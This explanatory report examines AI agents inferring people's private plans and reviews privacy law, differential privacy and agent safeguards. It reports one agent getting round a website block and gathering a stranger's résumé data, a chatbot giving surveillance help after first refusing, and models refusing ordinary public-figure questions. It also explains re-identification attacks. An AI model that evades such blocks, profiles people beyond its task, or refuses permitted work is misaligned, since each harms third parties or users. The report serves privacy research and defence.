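The GDPR has no general exemption for public information. If the retailer copies Mara's posts from an open web page, it still needs legal grounds, and it must normally tell her within a month that it has her data and where the data came from. The ban on using sensitive data has an exception for data the person has "manifestly made public", but Mara did this only with her posts, not with her pregnancy.

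The Court of Justice took a similarly narrow view in 2024, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. He had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court ruled that this didn't entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation, gathered from outside websites and apps, to show him personalised advertisements. If stating something publicly doesn't allow a company to process other data on the same subject, asking a question about cheese is very unlikely to allow an agent to infer a pregnancy.

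California, by contrast, excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal information. The exclusion originally covered only government records, but since 2023 it has also covered information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. The CCPA therefore doesn't apply to Mara's posts when the retailer collects them. If she had restricted them to a few friends, the exclusion probably wouldn't apply.

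The attorney general's opinion states that an inference can be personal information even if the business drew it from exempt public sources. The opinion interpreted the older, narrower exemption, so a retailer might argue that the wider one should cover anything inferred from public posts. That argument looks weak, because Mara never made the retailer's conclusion about her available to anyone.

### Who may see, correct or delete it?

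In France, Mara can ask the retailer for a copy of the data it holds about her, including the inference. If she objects to the inference being used for direct marketing, the retailer has to stop using it that way, whatever its own interests. She can also have the inference deleted if the retailer had no valid exception for using health data.

Correction is less straightforward. If Mara isn't pregnant, the entry "pregnant" is false, but "70 per cent likely to be pregnant" could still be accurate if about 70 per cent of women who write such posts are pregnant. She could argue that the retailer should at least record her denial, which is better evidence than the detail about cheese. A prediction about next May is even harder to correct, because nothing has happened yet that would prove it wrong.

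In California, Mara can also see the inference. According to the attorney general, the retailer may protect trade secrets such as its algorithm, but it can't withhold the conclusion merely because the algorithm produced it. She can also ask the retailer to correct inaccurate information. Her right to deletion under the CCPA, however, covers only information that the business collected from her. The retailer made the inference from posts on somebody else's website, so it can probably refuse to delete it. As a result, a woman can challenge a false entry about pregnancy but may be unable to have a true one deleted. A registered data broker would have to delete much more under the state's separate Delete Act.

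*AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) argues that all these rights fit AI models badly, because they assume that someone can find a piece of information and change or remove it. A model's ability to infer a pregnancy isn't stored as a record about Mara. A 2024 California amendment partly addressed this by confirming that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. Even if the retailer deletes the entry, the agent can repeat the search, so Mara should also ask the retailer to stop investigating her.

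### How the answers differ for Mara

| | In France | In California |
|---|---|---|
| Is the conclusion personal data? | Yes | Yes, because the retailer uses it for a profile |
| Is it sensitive? | Yes, and the retailer needs an exception, such as explicit consent | Yes, but the retailer may use it until she objects |
| Does it matter that her posts were public? | Probably not | The posts are exempt, but the conclusion probably isn't |
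| Can she see it? | Yes | Yes |
| Can she correct it? | Yes if it is inaccurate, though a probability is hard to dispute | The same |
| Can she have it deleted? | Yes, if the retailer had no right to use it | Probably not, unless a data broker holds it |

The biggest practical difference is who has to act first. The French retailer needs Mara's consent before it profiles her pregnancy, and asking would reveal its suspicion. The Californian retailer can start immediately, so Mara has to find out about the profiling before she can act.

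The gap is narrower when an intention reveals nothing sensitive. If the agent inferred only that Mara was about to move house, a French retailer could try to rely on its legitimate interests instead of consent. In California, she would lose the right to limit the use of sensitive information but could still ask to see the prediction. Dana's plan to resign also reveals nothing sensitive, and both laws cover employees.

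The CCPA and the GDPR offer little protection against a violent partner who runs an agent at home. The CCPA covers only businesses, mostly large ones or those that trade in data, and the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. A woman planning to leave would have to rely on other laws, such as those against stalking, and on any limits the developer built into the agent.

### A right to reasonable inferences

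Even where the GDPR applies, it gives people more control over the data that go into an inference than over the inference itself. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt criticised this in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), noting that the Court of Justice had sometimes read the law narrowly. In a 2014 case about residence permits, for example, the court held that the facts about an applicant were personal data but that officials' legal analysis of the application was not. Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that data protection law should also govern how organisations evaluate people.

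Their proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

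Dana's manager would struggle to meet these requirements. The manager might justify reading a professional profile but would find it harder to justify reading an anonymous forum. Showing that the agent was reliable would take a kind of test nobody has yet run. The third requirement, reliability, is the easiest to enforce because meeting it takes evidence. The other two depend on what a regulator considers acceptable, so they are more open to argument. The proposal requires more than accurate predictions, since an inference could pass the reliability test and still be unreasonable.

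The EU has not adopted this right, and the Commission's omnibus proposal doesn't include it. A June 2026 draft report in the European Parliament largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Keeping those safeguards would not fill the gap Wachter and Mittelstadt identified.

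Ogbogu would start even earlier, by requiring organisations to audit what their models can infer and publish impact assessments that regulators can enforce. An audit would help with a narrow product, such as a pregnancy score. But a general-purpose model can infer so much that the audit would probably find every sensitive attribute on the list, and a regulator would still have to decide which uses to allow.

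### The free-speech objection

American lawmakers face another obstacle, since a company can argue that a conclusion drawn from lawfully obtained information is an opinion protected by the First Amendment. The best precedent for this argument is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling records of individual doctors' prescriptions, or using them to market drugs, without the doctors' consent. The Court treated creating and sharing information as speech.

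*Sorrell* gives Mara's retailer only limited help, because the Court objected mainly that Vermont had singled out drug marketing while allowing many other people to use the same records. The Court indicated that a broader privacy law would be a different case. Clearview AI built a face-recognition database from public photographs. In 2021 an Illinois judge accepted that the company had some First Amendment protection, but still let a lawsuit against it proceed under a state law requiring consent for faceprints.

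The objection is strongest against a law that forbids reaching or expressing a conclusion. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would be vulnerable in the United States because an official would have to decide whether a company's opinion was reasonable. California's right to see an inference is easier to defend, since the retailer can still draw any conclusion about Mara. A law against using a prediction to deny Dana a promotion should be safer still, because it regulates what the employer does to her.

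### When the government draws the inference

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a warrant for a search. Traditionally, watching someone in public didn't count as a search. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that tracking a man's car by GPS for four weeks was a search, although anybody could have seen each journey. The judges observed that one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but that it reveals more if she goes to a baby shop a few weeks later. Lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic theory: observations can together amount to a search even if none of them would alone.

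The theory fits an agent that combines public records well, but courts have found it awkward to apply. The law professor Orin Kerr objected in 2012 that judges would have to decide how long the police may watch, which methods count and which observations to add together. The Supreme Court avoided these questions when it decided the GPS case the same year, as *United States v. Jones*. It ruled on the ground that officers had attached the tracker to the car, but five justices wrote or joined separate opinions that raised concerns about long-term tracking.

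In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained 127 days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court ruled that this was a search, because such records cover almost everywhere a person goes and let the police look back at anyone's past movements. It held that needing to infer the suspect's location from the records didn't change this, rejecting the government's argument that they were too imprecise to place him at the robberies on their own. The Court did not decide whether obtaining records for fewer than seven days would also be a search.

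The U.S. Supreme Court largely answered that question for phone location in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had a warrant requiring Google to provide data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google first supplied anonymised locations, then more detail on a shorter list, and finally the identities of three users, including Okello Chatrie. An appeals court panel had ruled that this was not a search because the police had obtained only two hours of his movements. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location, even over a short period.

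*Chatrie* gives people more protection than the mosaic theory would, because it covers even a small part of the location history, whether or not the police collect enough pieces to form a picture. The Court noted that Google recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, accurate to about 20 metres. It also compared the history to emails, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. This comparison would help Dana if investigators demanded her calendar from the company that runs her assistant. It would do little for her conference talk or Mara's posts, which the two women made public.

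Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* that the 6–3 ruling doesn't ban police from getting location histories. They can still do so with a valid warrant. They may also try to buy similar data from brokers, as Venntel's government customers did. Agencies have argued that a purchase isn't a search because they don't force anyone to hand over data. *Chatrie* concerned data that police demanded from Google, so it doesn't settle whether they can buy such data without a warrant.

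Both sides can find support in the Court's reasoning. The Court refused to treat Chatrie's data as unprotected merely because he had let Google store it, and someone whose weather app sells their location has hardly agreed to more than he did. But the government can argue that nobody expects privacy in records that any customer may buy. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for many government purchases of such records, but it did not become law in that Congress.

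## What anonymisation and differential privacy can protect

A warrant requirement limits who can get someone's location history, but it doesn't make the history any less revealing. The custodian, meaning the organisation that holds the records, can also change them before anyone else sees them. Anonymisation tries to break the link between records and named people. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the published results of an analysis.

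### Removing names and grouping records

The agency that buys health insurance for state employees in Massachusetts gave researchers the medical records of about 135,000 employees and relatives, and sold a copy to industry, believing the records were anonymous. As Sweeney (2002) explains in *k-Anonymity*, they still contained each patient's postcode, date of birth and sex. Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three facts beside voters' names. William Weld, the state's governor, lived there. Six people on the list had his date of birth, three of them were men, and of those, only Weld lived in his postcode area. An earlier analysis of census data suggested that those three facts could single out 87 per cent of Americans.

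Sweeney's remedy was to make such matches ambiguous. The custodian identifies the facts that outsiders could learn elsewhere, then blurs or deletes them until every combination appears in at least k records. If k is five, someone who knows Dana's age, sex and postcode will find at least five records that could be hers.

K-anonymity doesn't protect a secret that all the matching records share. In one of Sweeney's examples, where k is two, two Black women born in 1965 live in the same area and both have hypertension. Anyone who knows that one of them is in the table learns her illness without knowing which record is hers.

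The method also requires the custodian to know what outsiders can find out, which Sweeney admitted isn't always possible. Knowing this is even harder when an agent can search the web for anything that might match. The tests on Netflix data showed that even a few film ratings can identify someone.

Harvard and MIT ran into this problem when they published records of 476,532 students from their online learning platform, EdX. Experts had grouped the records in fives, but separately for each of 17 combinations of facts. Cohen (2022) put these combinations together in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* and found that 33,925 students were unique. Some might have been confused with students who had left questions blank, but 9,125 were unique even allowing for that. Cohen then searched LinkedIn by hand for people displaying the same course certificates, and identified three students with an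 estimated confidence of 90 to 95 per cent. According to the records, each had also failed to complete a course. Only three of 135 attempts produced a match, but the search needed only a $120 subscription.

Cohen also proved that grouping can fail even if the custodian treats every fact as known to outsiders. When software blurs only as much as it has to, the blurring itself reveals information. For example, if two otherwise identical records both have the answer to "retired?" hidden, one answer must be yes and the other no, because the software would not have needed to hide matching answers. The proof relies on specially constructed data, so it doesn't show how often this would work on ordinary datasets.

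### What differential privacy promises

Suppose a survey company asks all 10,000 employees at Dana's firm, in confidence, whether they plan to leave within a year, and publishes only the number who said yes. Someone who knew the other 9,999 answers could work out Dana's by subtraction. The company can prevent this by adding a random number to the count before publishing it.

Differential privacy sets a standard for how much such noise has to hide. A procedure M satisfies it if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results:

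P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Here D could be the survey with Dana answering yes, and D′ the same survey with her answering no. M is the procedure of counting the answers and adding noise, so M(D) is the total it publishes. The symbol ∈ means "is in", and S could be any range of totals, such as everything above 205. P is a probability that comes only from the random noise, since the answers are fixed. The number e is about 2.718, and the custodian chooses ε (epsilon), which can be zero or any positive number.

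If ε is zero, Dana's answer has no effect on how likely each result is. The same is true of everyone else's answers, so the results are useless. If ε is 1, changing Dana's answer can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

Noise for a count is commonly drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is equally likely to raise or lower the count and rarely produces large errors. At ε = 1, the published total is within three of the true total about 95 per cent of the time. An error of that size hardly matters if 200 of 10,000 employees plan to leave, but it makes the figure for a team of four too unreliable to use.

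An assessor should check which definition a custodian uses. The one above compares datasets in which one person's record has been replaced, whereas Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, compares datasets in which it has been added or removed. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an ε of 1 under Dwork's definition may be as weak as an ε of 2 under the one above. Many systems also add a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side, as *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) does. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, point out that if δ is one divided by the number of records, a procedure could publish one randomly chosen person's record in full and still satisfy the definition.

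### How repeated releases use up the protection

A published result can have a likelihood ratio of at most e^ε, the same measure used earlier for Dana's four public signals. If an observer starts with a 2 per cent probability that Dana plans to leave, or odds of 1 to 49, one release at ε = 1 can raise the odds to at most 2.72 to 49, a probability of about 5.3 per cent. This limit holds even if the observer already knows every other employee's answer.

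If the company repeats the survey, the ε values add up, as Bai, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*. Ten releases at ε = 1 give a total of 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. If Dana's answer stays the same, the basic bound allows the probability to reach about 99.8 per cent.

That is a ceiling, and most sets of ten releases would reveal less. If Dana was leaving and each release had fresh Laplace noise, an observer who knew all the other answers would typically put the chance of her leaving at around 45 per cent, still far above 2 per cent. The company could keep the ceiling at 5.3 per cent by using an ε of 0.1 for each survey, but each total could then easily be wrong by 20 or 30.

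No method avoids this trade-off entirely. A theorem by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, which the privacy blogger Ted describes in *Research highlights*, shows that publishing many fairly accurate statistics about a dataset lets an attacker reconstruct part of it. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, partly because people appear in many databases over a lifetime. The survey company can track its own releases, but nobody adds up Dana's total privacy loss across her bank, her phone company and her employer.

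### The smoker who never took part

Dwork uses the example of Mary, a smoker. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums go up. They would go up whether or not she took part, because the insurer needs only the finding and the fact that she smokes. The finding may also help Mary if she joins a programme to stop smoking. Differential privacy guarantees that taking part will make almost no difference to what happens to her, but it is not designed to prevent harm that comes from the finding itself.

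Dana is in Mary's position. Suppose a company studies thousands of past resignations and publishes, with differential privacy, how much more often people who resign rewrite their profiles than people who stay. The people in the study are well protected, but the manager's agent can still apply the finding to Dana. Similarly, Target could have protected the women on its baby-shower registry and still scored every other shopper.

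Researchers disagree about whether such an inference violates anyone's privacy. The argument became practical in 2021, when the US Census Bureau was preparing to use differential privacy. Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million voters in North Carolina from their surnames and neighbourhoods. They found that the predictions were about as accurate with the protected census data as with the older data, and concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

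Ten experts replied that this was a serious mistake. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues argued that the predictions came from a pattern in the population, which the census exists to reveal. Treating such patterns as violations would "define science to be a privacy attack". Because a prediction changes when someone moves house or changes their name, they concluded that it isn't really about the individual. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) similarly argues that if privacy means nobody's beliefs about a person may change after a data release, then discovering that smoking causes cancer violates every smoker's privacy.

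This is a good defence of the Census Bureau, which can't publish useful statistics without teaching people something, but a weak one for whoever applies those statistics to a particular person. A manager who applies a finding about people who quit to Dana, writes down a probability and blocks her promotion has reached a conclusion about an individual. Under contextual integrity, publishing the finding can be acceptable even if applying it to Dana is not.

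### Protection from the inference itself

Some researchers have tried to limit what an observer can infer about a person from anyone's records. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, measure the largest factor by which a release can change the odds of a fact about someone. Differential privacy keeps this factor within its usual limit if people's data are independent of one another, but the limit can be much weaker if the data are correlated.

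Suppose Dana's husband works at the same firm and they will move abroad together, so their survey answers always match. Changing her answer means changing his too, so at ε = 1 the limit on the likelihood ratio rises from e to e². An observer who knows about the couple could then raise their estimate from 2 per cent to about 13 per cent. Ghosh and Kleinberg make this point with identical twins, and show that with n identical people the exponent can grow to nε.

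Most correlations are weaker than this. Ghosh and Kleinberg add up how strongly each person's data depend on everyone else's. If the total is never more than 1 − δ (a different δ from the earlier allowance), the inferential limit is at most 2ε/δ. For example, if δ is 0.5, a regulator who wants an inferential limit of 1 can require an ε of 0.25. But the regulator has to know how strong the correlations are, and as the total approaches 1, the protection can become arbitrarily weak.

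Kifer and Machanavajjhala's framework, Pufferfish, makes such assumptions explicit. An expert specifies the possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that observers mustn't be able to tell apart, and what those observers might believe about how the data arose. A hospital could let people learn that Bob is ill while hiding whether he has cancer or AIDS. Differential privacy is the special case in which people's records are independent. The researchers give GPS traces and social networks as examples of data where records aren't independent.

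But neither approach necessarily protects Mary. In the special case that matches differential privacy, each imagined observer already has a fixed opinion about how common cancer is among smokers, so a study can't change what that observer believes about Mary. The expert could add observers who are unsure how common it is. Other smokers' records would then count as evidence about Mary, and protecting her would mean blurring the result the study was meant to find. Kifer and Machanavajjhala accept that a definition that protects against every possible belief leaves nothing useful to publish.

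Pufferfish's protection can also fail when a procedure is repeated. Bai and colleagues describe one that reveals nothing about the secret when run once but can expose the whole dataset when run twice. It publishes the real dataset beside a fake one in which the secret has the opposite value, and orders the two by that value, so an observer can't tell which is real. On the second run the real dataset appears again, but the fake one will probably be different, so the observer can identify the real one. The researchers prove that preventing such failures takes conditions much like those of differential privacy, and recommend adapting existing differential privacy methods, with ε adjusted for the correlations.

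### Public pages have no custodian

All these methods assume that a trusted custodian holds the raw records and publishes only protected results. Dwork says that analysts can never look at the raw data. An agent that opens Dana's professional profile, a conference programme and a forum thread is looking at raw data, and no custodian adds noise to it or keeps count of ε.

The conference organiser could hardly obscure the programme anyway, since people need to know who is speaking. Data brokers are custodians, so they could publish noisy totals instead of selling individual records. But much of their business depends on letting customers find particular people or devices, which differential privacy would prevent.

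### Where the methods still help

Differential privacy works best when the person using the data wants to know about a group. Wood, Altman and colleagues (2018) say in *Differential privacy* that researchers study it mainly for collecting, analysing and releasing aggregate statistics. Bai and colleagues list the Census Bureau, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Uber among the organisations that have deployed it. The Census Bureau had good reason to switch to it, since according to Bun and colleagues, the bureau's 2010 system was roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three-quarters of people's responses.

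With location data, a custodian can publish noisy counts of how many phones were in each district each hour. These counts would help a transport planner but wouldn't let a stalker follow one phone. The custodian must protect each person's whole history, because protecting each record separately gives very little protection. For example, a phone that records its position every two minutes produces 720 records a day. Even a strict ε of 0.01 per record adds up to 7.2 over the day, enough to raise a 2 per cent suspicion to as much as 96 per cent.

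Devices that send telemetry, or usage data, to software makers can add the noise themselves, so no trusted custodian is needed. Suppose a company wants to know how many people use a pregnancy feature. Each phone sends the true answer three-quarters of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, which gives an ε of about 1.1. If 20 per cent of 10,000 people use the feature, about 35 per cent of the phones will report yes. The company can use that share to estimate the true figure, usually to within two percentage points. But a yes from any one phone raises the probability that its owner uses the feature only from 20 to 43 per cent.

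An assessor can therefore learn very little about a product's privacy protection from the label "differentially private" alone. *What Are the Chances?* (2023) warns that organisations which don't explain the strength of their protection risk "privacy theater". An assessor should ask what the total ε is over a stated period, whether it covers a person or a single record, and who sees the data before the noise is added.

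Removing names and grouping records are still sensible steps when an organisation has to share individual records with a few recipients bound by contract. They prevent recipients from recognising someone by accident and make it harder to search for a particular person. They shouldn't be the only protection for records that anyone can download.

### False trails

A subject can also add noise by making misleading searches or posting false details. This protects much less than a custodian's noise, because the agent's other evidence is unchanged. Dana could follow a dozen house-sale pages to suggest that she is settling down, but the agent would still have the evidence that she rewrote her profile and connected with recruiters. Decoy web requests had the same weakness in Liang and colleagues' tests, where the attacker's list still contained the true topics.

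Decoys are more effective when people with nothing to hide use them too. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of leavers and 10 per cent of stayers rewrote their profiles. If 30 per cent of stayers routinely rewrote theirs, the likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 1.3, and Dana's probability of leaving, after all four signals, would drop from 55 to 29 per cent. A professional association could encourage this by reminding all its members to update their profiles every January.

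If mostly leavers disguise their activity, disguising it becomes a sign of leaving. If 10 per cent of leavers and 1 per cent of stayers use a decoy tool, using it has a likelihood ratio of 10, higher than that of any of Dana's original signals. Decoys can also lead to a harmful false conclusion, for instance if an insurer's agent treats decoy searches about an illness as real.

Leaving fewer traces is usually safer than adding false ones. If a woman planning to leave a violent partner also searches for flats in a decoy town, the real town is still among the searches he can see. Searching on a device he can't see avoids this. But she can't withhold what other people publish about her.

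### Limiting leakage along a chain of agents

Noise and false trails change the data an agent receives, but developers can also train agents to pass on less. They often arrange agents in a chain, where one interprets a request, another reasons about it and a third checks the answer. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied how much the final answer reveals about private information held by each agent. They measured this as mutual information, which is how much seeing an output reduces uncertainty about a secret. It is zero if the two are unrelated.

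Their theorem covers a chain in which each agent's output may reveal only a limited amount about that agent's own secret. The limit for the final answer is the sum of the agents' limits, each doubled once for every later agent. For five agents with equal limits, the total is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1, or 31 times the individual limit. The first agent accounts for more than half of this, so it needs the strictest control.

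Asif and Amiri then trained agents with a penalty for leakage as well as for wrong answers, using a small neural network to estimate the leakage. They tested chains of two to five agents on medical and financial questions and on PrivacyLens, a benchmark based on contextual integrity. In a chain of five agents built on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the training cut average leakage on the medical questions from 1.05 to 0.14. The share of cases in which an attacker inferred the secret fell from 79 to 30 per cent, a large improvement, while success on harmless tasks fell modestly, from 87 to 81 per cent.

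The experiments provide less support for the theorem than Asif and Amiri suggest. Without the new training, leakage rose as chains got longer, which they present as confirmation. But they measured how much each agent leaked about its own secret on average, whereas the theorem is about how much the final answer reveals about all the secrets together. Their estimates can also be too low if the neural network misses a pattern that a better attacker would find.

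The theorem assumes that the agents' secrets are independent and that information moves only along the chain. Dana's own assistant could easily break both assumptions. If one of its agents reads her calendar and another reads her pension enquiries, both hold evidence of the same plan to resign, and a shared memory would let information bypass the chain. The training method could still help her assistant keep that plan out of an email to a colleague, if its developer can retrain the models. It would not help against the manager's agent, because the conclusion about Dana is the output the manager asked for.

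## Limiting what an agent collects, concludes and discloses

The manager's agent accepts the request, gets access to records, searches for more and links them to Dana. It then concludes that she is leaving, stores that conclusion and reports it. The manager acts on it, and Dana loses a promotion. Developers and employers can set a limit at any of these steps, but a limit at one often does nothing at the others. For example, software that stops an agent from emailing outsiders would not stop it from telling the manager about Dana.

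Most of the research tests whether an agent leaks its user's information to somebody else, as Dana's assistant would if it told a colleague about her resignation. Far fewer studies test whether an agent declines to help its user work out a third party's plans. The manager's agent could get a perfect score on a leakage test because it tells only the manager, who is its user. An assessor who sees a good privacy score should therefore check whose information the agent was protecting.

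### Purpose and access

The earliest limit is on what users may ask for. A model provider can train its model to refuse requests to track or profile people, and can close the accounts of users who break its rules. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), the tool was meant to identify human-rights demonstrations and pass the findings to the Chinese authorities. A provider can ban an account only after noticing what it is used for, and can't stop someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

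Refusals take effect sooner but are unreliable. Hussain put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website in spring 2026 and got substantive help with 33 of them. Some answers began with a refusal but then gave detailed instructions or working code. Hussain chose the requests to explore what the chatbot would produce, so the 60 per cent rate is not an estimate of how often it helps people who really want to spy on someone. An ordinary engineer could also have made some of the requests, such as one for a facial recognition system with several cameras.

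Models may refuse even less often when they work as agents. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested requests to send someone private information about a third party, and found that models refused less when they acted through tools, though the size of the drop varied. A low success rate can also reflect a lack of ability rather than restraint. In the linkage tests by Ko and colleagues, o4-mini hardly ever declined, but it identified fewer people than Claude 4.5 because it was worse at matching records.

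Refusals also obstruct legitimate work. *ToolSmith* (2026), a study of agents that search using images and text, reports that GPT-5 declined questions such as who a photograph shows or where a researcher works, even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. As a result, GPT-5 scored below much smaller open models on some of the benchmarks. *MultiPriv* (2025) found that refusal rates on privacy tasks varied widely with the model, the category of information and the language of the request, which suggests that many refusals depend on something other than the risk to the person concerned.

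The wording of a request often doesn't show whether an agent should answer it. A woman who has left a violent partner might ask an agent whether he is planning to move to her town, and he might ask the same about her. If the agent refuses both requests, she goes without information she may need to stay safe. Asking for a reason doesn't solve the problem, because he will give a plausible one.

Limiting which documents an assistant can retrieve avoids judging people by how they word their questions. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a software gate between an assistant and an organisation's documents. Someone accountable for the policy labels each document with its sensitivity and the roles that may read it. When a member of staff asks the assistant a question, the gate checks their role. For documents about individuals, it also checks whether the staff member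 has an authorised relationship with the individual, so a doctor can read the charts of their own patients but not everyone's. The gate never reads the question, so clever wording can't open a document. The assistant receives only documents that pass these checks, so it can't leak the others.

The researchers tested the gate on 105 invented clinic documents and 24 invented people, and it followed the hand-written policy in all 2,520 combinations, as a fixed rule should. The more informative experiment used language models instead of a person to write the labels. The models got a document's sensitivity right 78 to 86 per cent of the time but reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23 to 80 per cent of documents. Depending on the model, the gate then released 9 to 64 documents to people who should not have had them and blocked 26 to 100 of the 259 requests that the policy allowed. When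 the same model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 decisions changed.

Thornton and colleagues conclude that models can describe what a document contains but shouldn't decide who receives it. Only one person wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' errors may be points on which two people would also disagree, but that can't explain why the models' own answers were inconsistent. In a separate test on court cases about American health privacy law, the most accurate model approved 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

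An employer could use such a gate to keep Dana's personnel file and calendar from her manager's agent. But the gate checks each document separately, so if managers may read the staff directory, training records and travel bookings, the agent can read all three, whatever they reveal together. The gate also doesn't control access to the public web, where the agent found most of its evidence about Dana.

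### Search and linkage

Limits on searching matter because agents can investigate people without being asked to. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5 whose user wanted a summary of an online data file. When the website returned an error for too many requests, the agent looked for copies elsewhere, tried to get round the block, gathered contact and profile data from somebody's résumé, and wrote an email asking for a working link. The researchers call this "autonomous doxxing", after the practice of publishing someone's private details. Checking the user's purpose would not have revealed a problem, because the user only wanted a summary.

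An agent needs very little information to start profiling someone. The agent in *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) typically starts from a full name and an affiliation. It assembled profiles of real people that were over 90 per cent accurate, in under ten minutes and for less than $3 each. The researchers list large-scale screening by headhunters among the likely motives for such profiling. The accuracy figure covers facts about people, so it is only weak evidence of how well such an agent would predict their plans.

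A developer can restrict the agent to approved sources, forbid it to match anonymous accounts to named people, or limit the number of pages it opens about one person. An instruction not to link records almost entirely stopped Claude 4.5 from doing so on Ko and colleagues' business questions. Rules in the surrounding software are more reliable, because they apply even when the model fails to follow an instruction. But they also hinder fraud investigators, who have to link records, and anyone who needs to work out which of two people called Dana Smith gave a talk.

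Software limits fail when the linking happens inside the model. A log can record that the agent opened Dana's profile and then a forum thread, both permitted pages, but it may not record that the model linked the two by a shared turn of phrase. An assessor can test for this by planting an invented person's anonymous account among the permitted pages and checking whether the agent's later statements use information from it.

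Searching can expose the user as well. Brave, which makes a web browser, ran agents on 180 shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay, using two agent frameworks and three models, for 1,080 runs in all. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* gives the example of an agent that reveals its user is divorced while buying glucose tests. It could do this by typing it into a search box, or through the links and options it chooses. In the experiment, agents gave away more through the links and options they chose than through the text they typed. Telling them to protect privacy wasn't enough to prevent this and sometimes made it worse.

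When the researchers removed irrelevant personal information by hand before the agent started, it completed up to 17.9 per cent more tasks. Brave takes this as evidence that privacy and usefulness support each other. That is a fair conclusion for shopping, where somebody could tell beforehand that a divorce was irrelevant. It's harder to tell what is irrelevant when Dana asks an assistant to plan her spring, because almost anything in her calendar might matter.

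### The conclusion

Someone can draw some conclusions about a person by combining answers that are each harmless on their own. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal studied this in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), using groups of agents that each held a different data table. In their example, one agent knows which customer number belongs to John, another knows what each customer bought, and a third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and conclude that he is worried about his heart.

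The researchers wrote 119 scenarios in which reaching the conclusion requires several answers. The conclusion is harmful in some scenarios and harmless in others. They gave the questioner a correct plan for getting the information, so the tests measure how well the defences work against a competent attacker. The table gives the results for two of the three defender models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: harmful conclusions blocked | Gemini 2.5 Pro: harmless ones allowed | GPT-5: harmful conclusions blocked | GPT-5: harmless ones allowed |
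|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons about its own table | 34% | 66% | 71% | 64% |
| Each agent also knows the sensitive combinations and past questions | 39% | 74% | 92% | 64% |
| Each agent also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 97% | 53% | 94% | 62% |
| Agents pool their histories and vote, and one objection blocks the answer | 90% | 70% | 88% | 66% |

With reasoning alone, Gemini blocked 34 per cent of the harmful conclusions and also failed to deliver 34 per cent of the harmless ones, so it wasn't distinguishing between them. Estimating the questioner's aims blocked nearly all the harmful conclusions but also almost half of the harmless ones. Patil and colleagues prefer voting because it gave the best balance, though for GPT-5 it was slightly worse than two simpler defences. Even with voting, Gemini blocked the harmful conclusion and allowed the harmless one in only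 62 per cent of matched pairs.

The better defences also had a list of the sensitive combinations. A company could write such a list for its own tables, but nobody can list every set of facts that might suggest a resignation. The defences also need the agents that hold the separate facts to cooperate. Dana's conference organiser, her professional network and the forum don't share information about who has been asking. Only the manager's agent combines the facts, so the limit has to be placed on that agent, even though the manager doesn't want one.

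An employer can still ban an agent from predicting named employees' resignations, as suggested earlier. Managers would lose some warnings that an employee may leave, which might have led to a pay rise for that employee. The ban would also be easy to evade by asking for a "retention priority" or an "engagement score", so an assessor should check whether the agent gives the same prediction under another name in the same conditions.

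*GraphProfiler* (2026) offers a more precise tool, which builds a graph of what someone has written and shows which records support each sensitive inference. A developer can then remove or blur those records and leave the rest. For Dana, it might show that three of her four signals came from one conference invitation. The researchers acknowledge that the same system could make profiling easier by showing snoops which records matter most.

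### Memory

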